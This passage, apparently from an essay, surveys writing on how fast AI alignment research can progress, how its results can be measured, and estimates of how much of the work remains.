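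Alignment research also lacks some of the conditions that helped machine learning. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* thinks that interpretability is popular because it has well-defined projects and quick feedback, and that most other work that could help align very capable AI has neither. *Safety timelines how long will it take to solve alignment* proposes measuring progress by having a panel of 15 experts judge whether a proposed solution would make advanced AI benefit humanity. Such a panel is much slower than a benchmark, and its members could all make the same mistake. Even thousands of AI-generated proposals would not help much if nobody could reliably tell which ones worked.

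Where researchers can measure results, alignment may progress much like the rest of machine learning. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) calls for more compute and repeated experiments to improve honesty, monitoring and the ability to follow a user's intent, and rejects the idea that alignment is missing one clever insight. AI can help with these experiments, but the essay warns against waiting for AI to solve the problem, because companies will keep using it for increasingly important work in the meantime.

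Alignment research also has to keep pace with the systems it is meant to make safe. If AI makes alignment research and capabilities research both ten times faster, alignment is no more likely to be ready in time. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares the person-years alignment would require with those spent on earlier projects, and judges it harder than the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Its rough guess is that researchers have done about 10 to 20% of the work and are not on track to finish before AI exceeds human abilities. The percentage is very uncertain because nobody knows how much work alignment will take in total.
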